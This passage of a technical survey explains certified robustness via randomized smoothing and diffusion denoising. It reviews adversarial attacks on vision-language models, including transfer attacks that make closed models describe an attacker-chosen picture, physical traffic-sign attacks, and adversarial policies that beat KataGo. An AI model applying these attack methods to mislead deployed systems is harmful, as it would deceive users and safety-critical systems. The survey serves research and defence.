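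4. If the bound is above one half, return "cat" and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the label that won the first 100 votes may owe part of its lead to luck.

If the top label's share is at least p₁ and every other label's share is at most p₂, the theorem gives:

certified radius = σ ÷ 2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The procedure makes the cautious assumption that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, which gives the two-class form:

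certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the results are:

- A vote share of 0.99 certifies 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.
- A vote share of 0.80 certifies about 0.42.
- A vote share of 0.51 certifies about 0.01.

The cautious assumption can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If "cat" has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the two-class form certifies a radius of 0.13, while the full formula certifies 0.38.

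Using a lower bound instead of the true share also makes the radius a little smaller. If the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 copies "cat", the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 1.15. With 990 out of 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

### Why a small shift can't overturn the vote

An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise level σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the base classifier receives almost the same mixture of pictures.

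To turn this into a guarantee, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would suffer most from the shift, among all those with the same vote share. The further a noisy picture lies in the direction of the shift, the more the shift raises its probability. The attacker therefore gains most if all the misclassified copies lie as far as possible in that direction, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. For a shift of ℓ2 length δ, this worst case gives:

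vote share after the shift ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ ÷ σ)

If σ = 0.5 and "cat" gets 80% of the votes, a shift of 0.2 leaves it with at least 67%. A shift of 0.42 could reduce its share to 50%, so the certificate covers only shifts smaller than 0.42.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the actual distance to the boundary. The first cat picture in the linear cat-or-dog model had a score of 0.5 and an ℓ2 boundary distance of 0.90. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes its score with a standard deviation of 0.277, so about 96% of the noisy copies keep the label "cat", and the formula gives a radius of 0.90. For a deep network, the vote may hold beyond the certified radius. But Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for some classifier with the same shares, the vote would change just beyond that radius.

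Random noise can help prove something about attacks because it is large enough to expose a nearby boundary. Sutton and colleagues found that random changes rarely did this, but their longest random changes were only ten times the length of the adversarial one. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28. If a flat boundary lies 0.1 away, 42% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side of it, and the weak vote shows that the picture is vulnerable. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the base classifier may still be easy to fool on a single picture without noise.

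### How the number of copies limits the radius

The formula gives an unlimited radius when the vote share is exactly 1, but no finite sample can establish that. Suppose all n copies receive the same label. With a permitted failure rate α, the best lower bound is α^(1/n), so:

largest certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.99993 and the limit is about 3.8σ. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 4.35σ with a million. Increasing σ is a much more effective way to certify larger radii than adding copies, but more noise also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

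*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) shows both effects on ImageNet, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The table gives the vote's clean accuracy and its certified robust accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
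| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros are at radii above the limit of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. Papers usually report the best score at each radius, which can make a method look better than any one classifier it produces. The 71.1% at radius 0.5 and the 29.5% at radius 2.0 belong to different classifiers, and a user has to choose between them before seeing the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs.

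### Removing the noise first

An ordinary network classifies noisy copies badly because it wasn't trained on pictures like them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy pictures. Carlini and colleagues instead kept an ordinary classifier and put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. The theorem still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The long, random calculation that made purification defences so hard to test doesn't help an attacker here, and the defender doesn't rely on it to stop attacks.

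A diffusion model learns to recover pictures from mixtures of this kind:

mixture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from step to step, so later steps contain more noise. Dividing the mixture by √a gives the picture plus noise with variance (1 − a) ÷ a. Carlini and colleagues find the step where this variance equals σ². If σ is 0.5 on the model's scale of pixel values, a is 0.8. They multiply the noisy copy by √0.8, use the model to estimate the clean picture, and pass that estimate to the classifier.

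They estimate the clean picture in one step, whereas purification defences remove the noise in many small steps. When Carlini and colleagues tried the full process, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, the result was sharper but often contained invented details that changed what the picture showed. A single estimate is blurrier but more faithful, and takes far less time. *DiffSmooth* (2023) supports this choice by proving that the single estimate approximates the average of the pictures the full process could produce, which is close to the original under mild conditions.

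Training on many noise levels also seems to make diffusion models better denoisers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was right on 60.1% of pictures when the denoiser had trained only on that noise level, and on 72.3% when it had trained on the full range. At high noise levels, even a single estimate can suggest the wrong object. This may explain why Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 3.0, compared with 23.4% for an earlier smoothing method.

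Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, tried to make the classifier tolerate these mistakes through adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise. For each training picture, they drew random noise and adjusted it with a PGD-like step so that the denoised picture would mislead the classifier as much as possible. They then trained the classifier on the denoised picture.

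### The best certified scores

The table gives certified robust accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius. The CIFAR-10 row for Carlini and colleagues is for a vision transformer that they briefly fine-tuned on denoised pictures.

| Dataset and source | Pictures tested | Copies of each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | – | 49% | – | 37% | 19% | 12% |
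| ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | – | 71.1% | – | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | – | 74% | – | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | 10,000 | 100,000 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 100,000 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% | – | – |

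Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest ImageNet scores here, but they tested only 100 pictures, so the sampling error is about 5 points. Their method certified six more pictures at radius 0.5, five more at 1.0 and one more at 2.0 than Carlini and colleagues' method, which they retested with training on denoised pictures. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues score higher at the two smaller radii and Hedayatnia and colleagues at the two larger ones, though Carlini and colleagues used a much larger classifier that had also trained on pictures from outside the dataset.

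In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add randomness both to the input and inside a Lipschitz-limited network. They claim to beat earlier certified defences, but their scores are lower than the best in the table at every radius reported for both, for example 41.1% on ImageNet at radius 1.0. Their comparisons also need caution, because they list plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 at 0% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%.

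Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, while smoothing certifies 54.3% with Carlini and colleagues' classifier and 37% with Cohen and colleagues' much older one. Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on more images, which may explain part of its lead over LipNeXt.

The two kinds of research usually report different radii on CIFAR-10, but a certificate for 0.5 also covers every smaller change. Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% of pictures at radius 0.5, so they certify at least that many at 108/255 (0.424), where LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. A version trained only on CIFAR-10 still certified 63.8% at radius 0.5, so the lead doesn't depend on outside pictures. The published scores don't show which is better at LipNeXt's two smaller radii.

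### What a certificate costs

On one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1,500 hours, which matches the estimate in *RRISE* (2026).

A diffusion model adds to the computing time. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 copies a second on an A100, a faster processor, so one certificate takes about two minutes and the full test set about two weeks. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. If that is the time for one copy, a certificate with 10,000 copies would take over four hours, or about eight minutes if it is the time for the whole batch. A Lipschitz network needs only one run per certificate.

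Classifying a picture is much faster than certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain often by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a change within the certified radius.

Two recent methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and corrects its errors using a set of calibration pictures. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally hold on average over pictures from the same source, which is weaker than a guarantee for each picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, and claims to be almost ten times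 as fast. Smoothing noise moves the input far from the original picture, where a linear approximation may be poor, so the result is a proof only if the method also bounds the approximation's error.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify a picture that isn't robust, and that even a failure rate below 0.1% is too high where security is critical. They add that reducing the rate takes many more copies. This problem seems minor, judging by the formula for the largest radius. Cutting the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers that radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the failure rate. Computing time is a much stronger objection, and it also explains why so many scores are computed from a few hundred pictures.

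### Attacks that change every pixel a little

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to ℓ∞ budgets in high dimensions because it certifies an ℓ2 radius. As with LipNeXt, that radius must be at least √d × ε to cover every ℓ∞ attack of size ε, where d is the number of pixel values.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5 also holds for every ℓ∞ attack at 2/255. This is close to the 66.0% from certified training in the previous section, with higher clean accuracy (91.2% compared with 83.5%). But a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which is well beyond the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

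A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so covering every change within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies, the noise level σ must be at least 1.6 to reach that radius, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier had already fallen to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Their largest certified radius, 3.0, covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255.

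Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If you double a picture's width and height by copying each pixel, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so σ and the certified ℓ2 radius can both double. But √d doubles too, so the ℓ∞ change that the certificate covers stays the same. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms better. For Gaussian noise, they proved that the vote shares alone can't certify any change outside the ℓ2 radius, even one that moves each pixel value only slightly.

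## Are today's large models still vulnerable?

Vision-language models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are still vulnerable. They are far larger than most of the networks described so far, learn from much broader data and answer questions about a picture in ordinary language rather than sorting small pictures into a fixed list of classes. Some also reason at length before answering. In August 2026, researchers without access to the weights of five such models changed each pixel value in a picture by at most 16/255. In 56% to 81% of tests, the models then described something close to a different picture that the researchers had chosen.

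### How an altered picture misleads a language model

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a language model, which processes the embeddings together with the user's question. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models use the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to give matching pairs similar embeddings.

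An attacker can aim at the embedding instead of a label. Starting from a picture x of a dog, the attacker chooses a target picture, say of a clock, and searches for a small change that moves the dog's embedding towards the clock's:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: 1 − cos( f(x + δ), f(target) )

Here f is the encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the dog at (1, 0) and the clock at (0, 1). If the attack moves the dog picture's embedding to (0.3, 0.95), its similarity is 0.95 to the clock and 0.30 to the original dog. A person still sees a dog, but the language model receives an embedding close to the clock's.

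Such attacks succeed much more often on some open models than on others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or the attack may have been poorly suited to it.

### Models with secret weights

An attacker can't compute gradients through a closed model, but can alter a picture to fool open encoders and rely on the attack transferring to the closed model. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked five open encoders at once. They matched the embeddings of picture regions as well as of the whole picture, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the result would depend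 less on the quirks of any one encoder.

Each closed model described both the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5. The table gives success rates for 1,000 pairs of 224 × 224 pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
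|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues tested their own attack, but they had tuned it on older models, so the tuning probably did not inflate these scores. The GPT-5.6 models looked much more robust under the earlier attacks.

Size made no visible difference in one direct comparison. The attack succeeded on 82.1% of pairs for the 7-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and on 82.3% for the 72-billion-weight version. Newer closed models were at most slightly more robust. The success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found small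 GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models to an attack that altered both a picture and its accompanying text.

A budget of 16/255 is four times the usual ImageNet limit, and these attacks are much less effective with smaller budgets. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured this with an attack that first queries the target model 121 times about each picture, covering up parts of it to find which ones most affect the model's answers. The attack then concentrates its changes on those parts. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs.

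| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | at most 5% | 70% |

The low rates at 4/255 are weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker had no gradients from the target model and had to make it describe one particular picture. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is reduced by any error that any attack can cause.

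These rates also depend on how strictly the researchers define success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accepted a similarity score of 0.3. Requiring 0.5, as Jia and colleagues did, lowers the rates at 16/255 to 69%, 59% and 31%. People who checked 300 outputs from a query-free version of the attack agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time, which gives the lower threshold some support.

The two papers' results differ more for an older method called M-Attack, which both tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a success rate of 9%, but Jia and colleagues report 42.5% despite their stricter threshold. The papers used different sets of open encoders and different numbers of pairs, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

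Simple filters offer some protection. On six slightly older closed models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.5% of 100 pairs without a filter and 80.3% after JPEG compression. The rate fell to 60.5% when they replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and to 58.7% with a trained purifier. They hadn't designed the attack to get past these filters, and an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

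### Making the encoder robust

If the encoder is the weak point, a developer can retrain it without changing the language model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP takes only a few epochs and far less computation than adversarial training from scratch. The aim is an encoder that stays robust even on tasks its developers didn't anticipate.

One such method, FARE, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder f to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f₀ gives the clean picture:

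minimise over f: average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of distance( f(x + δ), f₀(x) ) ]

The new encoder can replace the old one inside a larger model because it gives clean pictures roughly the same embeddings. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes this use and extends the method to CLIP's text encoder.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. On a standard set of questions about pictures, the ordinary version scored 0% under white-box attack, the version with a FARE encoder scored 23%, and Delta2 scored 61%. Delta2's developers adversarially trained its encoder on web-scale data, then continued adversarial training while teaching the whole model to follow instructions about pictures.

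Robust encoders still lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Given 200 clean photographs and 30 possible answers for each, the ordinary LLaVA was right on 69.5%, the FARE version on 61.5% and Delta2 on 62.0%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP also did worse than the ordinary one in most tests of natural variation, meaning variation that occurs without an attacker.

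Scale does seem to help when training is adversarial. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an image classifier with about a billion weights, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255, nine points above the best leaderboard network described earlier, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Large models trained in the ordinary way do not gain this robustness from their size.

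### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model can spend more computation on a question by writing out more intermediate steps. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this helps a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts pictures. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning made o1 more accurate on these pictures, without any adversarial training for the task. But McDonald and colleagues point out that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown. Accuracy on the clean versions also rose, so part of the gain may have come from generally better image recognition.

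McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered picture. They asked several models to classify the Attack-Bard pictures, first directly and then with written reasoning. The two largest models had to choose among 1,000 answers and the others among 30, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
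|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion weights | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Only the two robust models improved significantly on attacked pictures by the researchers' strict standard, but the gain for ordinary LLaVA was only six pictures smaller than the gain for the FARE version. When Delta2 answered directly, it was just as accurate on attacked pictures as on clean ones, so these attacks hardly affected it. Its gain from reasoning is therefore little evidence of whether reasoning would help against attacks that do work on it.

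A second experiment used white-box PGD against the LLaVA models, with a very large budget of 64/255. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that stated the correct answer (for example, that a ball was round) and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Repeating this sentence five times raised the average number of steps needed to fool the model from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. Stating the answer once raised Delta2's average to 51, so most of the benefit came from the hint and less from the extra computation. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason, showed a significant gain from thousands of extra words or word fragments of reasoning only after the researchers had made its encoder robust.

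Reasoning in text doesn't change the embeddings that the encoder has already produced, which may explain why it seems to give these models little protection. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks in a picture but still gave the attacker's answer. Without querying the target models, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 60% of pairs with extended reasoning and 64% without it, a difference well within the sampling error. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model's internal zooming and highlighting also failed to recover the relevant evidence. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning made text models less robust when an attacker could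 see the reasoning.

### Signs, faces and other objects

An attacker who alters a road sign doesn't control the pixels that reach the classifier. The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and the attacker has to find one design that works in most of these views:

maximise over allowed designs s: average over views t of L( f(t(s)), y )

Here t turns the printed design into a camera image and y is the sign's correct label. Attackers use the same averaging against randomised defences. The attacker can't adjust the rest of the scene, but can change the object by far more than 8/255, as long as passers-by don't find it suspicious. The same is true of someone trying to fool a face-recognition camera with patterned glasses. A certificate that covers small changes to every pixel gives no assurance against these attacks.

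*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, although the researchers had only black-box access. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on various commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but few worked across systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

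The 2024 study attributes part of this to memory, since many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of camera frames, and the car takes 60 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and a single detection would be enough for the system to store the sign. Memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one success might be enough. The success rate on single images can therefore be a poor guide to what the car will do.

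Both sign studies, like the attacks on closed models above, are demonstrations by researchers. They show that commercial systems can fail in this way, but don't measure how often such attacks happen outside tests.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs are a separate test of whether very high average skill protects a system in the worst case. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. An adversary may play any legal move, so its attacks aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in vision, because the programs play far better than any human, the choice of moves is limited, and there is no inherent trade-off between playing well and playing robustly.

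Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversary was not a strong player. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captured the ring after KataGo failed to detect the threat. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt (*Adversarial policies in Go*).

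KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. They measured KataGo's search effort in visits, the number of steps its search takes before a move, and put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The table includes further results from two accounts of the project, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

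| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | Later ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
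| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary if it could search a little. But new adversaries found other versions of the ring that differed in ways people consider minor, and the gift attack exploited a separate mistake in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Attacking also took less computation than defending. Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo version it beat, and the separately trained ring adversary took less than 5%.

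More search helped against some adversaries much more than others. Raising the visits from 512 to 4,096 made the separately trained ring attack almost completely ineffective, but the final-round adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the number needed for superhuman play.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the vulnerability came from convolutional networks, which all the affected programs used. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it lost to the ring attack too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. Its only opponent has the same weakness, so the program may never encounter the positions that would expose it.

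## How much does robustness differ from one data point to the next?

The robust accuracies that Crawford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 give a first idea of the spread. Subtracting each figure from the one at the next smaller budget gives the share of pictures that first failed in between:

| Budget at which the attack first succeeded | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
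| 3/255 or less (or wrong without an attack) | 96.3% | 16.8% |
| Between 3/255 and 5/255 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Between 5/255 and 8/255 | 0% | 17.2% |
| Between 8/255 and 16/255 | 0% | 47.4% |
| Above 16/255, or never | 0.7% | 14.2% |

After standard training, nearly every picture is within 3/255 of a boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most pictures, but by very unequal amounts. About a sixth of the pictures still fail at 3/255, while a seventh withstand the attack at 16/255. The 0.7% in the standard column probably survived because the attack was faulty rather than because they are very robust. The same share survived at 5/255, 8/255 and 16/255, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues list among the warning signs of a failed attack.

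### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy at every budget. It starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget reaches the boundary distances of more pictures. The curve is steepest where many pictures have similar distances. Risse and colleagues recommend such curves as the standard way to compare classifiers, though they plot the error rate, so their curves rise with the budget.

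Suppose two models both classify the same ten pictures correctly. Model A has a boundary distance of 1/255 on five of them and 20/255 on the other five. Model B has distances of 7/255 and 9/255.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of model A | Robust accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 50% | 0% |

The two models tie on a benchmark that tests only at 8/255, but model B is much better against a weaker attacker and model A against a stronger one. The area under each curve equals the average boundary distance, if misclassified pictures count as zero. Model A has the higher average, 10.5/255 compared with 8/255 for model B, even though it leaves half of its pictures almost unprotected.

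A curve can also show that training has fitted a model to one budget. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained on adversarial examples with an extra term that rewards large margins. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed near the training budget of 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just past that distance for many pictures, as in model B, where half of the pictures pass a test at 8/255 but fail at 9/255.

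### Distances found by proof

Curves computed from attacks overestimate robustness whenever an attack misses an adversarial example. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the largest ℓ∞ budget at which a complete verifier could prove that each picture's label stays correct. Their program tests several budgets at once. If the verifier proves a picture safe at 0.02, the program cancels the tests at smaller budgets, and if it finds a counterexample at 0.03, the program cancels those at larger ones. It then tests budgets between 0.02 and 0.03.

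Bosman and colleagues tested 12 small networks for handwritten digits, all trained in the ordinary way. For 11 of them, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. For example, if the median distance were 0.02 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm 0.5, about two thirds of the pictures would have distances between 0.012 and 0.033. About one in 44 would be below 0.007 and as many above 0.054, more than seven times as far. The statistical test they used can reject a log-normal distribution but can't confirm one, so other distributions with a similar shape remain possible.

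Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the distances in most cases, and that most of the resulting distributions were no longer log-normal. The distributions for training and test pictures did not differ significantly, even after adversarial training. By contrast, the robust accuracy of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was almost 50 percentage points higher on training pictures than on test pictures. Perhaps Bosman and colleagues' smaller networks couldn't fit their decision boundaries to individual training pictures as easily.

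They also compared the same picture across networks. A picture far from the boundary in one network tended to be far from it in the others, though this correlation was weaker for test pictures. Some pictures that one network misclassified after a tiny change needed a considerably larger change to fool another. The networks could also give the same picture different wrong labels. A picture's robustness therefore depends on both the picture and the network.

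### Average-case robustness

A point's distance to the decision boundary measures only how close the nearest error is. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine two points that both have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but the classifier is correct on 99% of the neighbourhood around the first and only 1% around the second. Robust accuracy counts both as failures, although random noise would rarely cause an error near the first point and would nearly always cause one near the second.

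They therefore measure how often noise leaves the decision unchanged:

average-case robustness at x = probability that x + noise gets the same label as x

The noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. This probability is also the vote share that randomized smoothing uses to calculate a certified radius, but here it describes the original classifier. Like a certificate, it measures whether a decision is stable, not whether it is correct.

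For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability has an exact formula:

average-case robustness = Φ( score ÷ (σ × length of the weights) )

In the linear cat-or-dog model with σ = 0.5, the divisor is 0.5 × 0.554, or 0.277. The cat picture with a score of 0.5 gets about 0.96, as in the earlier smoothing example. The one with a score of 2 gets Φ(7.22), which is within one part in a trillion of 1. Both pictures have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget of 4, so robust accuracy at that budget would not distinguish them.

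For this linear model, average-case robustness ranks pictures in the same order as the ℓ2 boundary distance, because both depend on the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The two rankings can differ in a deep network, because its boundary may bend towards a picture in a few directions and away from it in most others.

With more than two classes, the calculation has to avoid counting the same noise twice. Suppose noise has a 5% chance of making "dog" beat "cat" and a 5% chance of making "fox" beat "cat". Then "cat" keeps its lead 90.25% of the time if the two events are independent, and 95% of the time if they always happen together. Han and colleagues handle this with a multivariate normal distribution, which accounts for how closely the directions towards the rival classes align.

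Two robustness estimators for deep networks approximate the margin over each rival class with a linear function. The Taylor estimator uses the margin and gradient at the original picture. The MMSE estimator averages both over a few noisy copies, which makes the approximation more accurate farther from the original picture. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the MMSE estimates were closer than the Taylor estimates to the results of sampling 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. Both estimators were more accurate with less noise, and the MMSE estimator was accurate over a wider range of noise levels on smoother networks.

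The MMSE estimator needs only about five copies. When the program handled the copies one at a time, the estimator took 6 seconds for 50 pictures on a graphics processor, while sampling took almost 20 minutes. When the program handled them in batches, the times were 2 and 35 seconds. Batching therefore reduces the estimator's speed advantage from about 200-fold to about 18-fold.

Han and colleagues tested whether pictures with high and low average-case robustness look recognisably different. They took the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pictures in each CIFAR-10 class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It was right on 92% of held-out pictures, compared with 58% when they chose the groups by the original classifier's confidence. Each held-out set had only 50 pictures, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The less robust pictures tended to have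 neutral colours and an object that resembled its background, while the more robust ones tended to be bright, with strong contrast.

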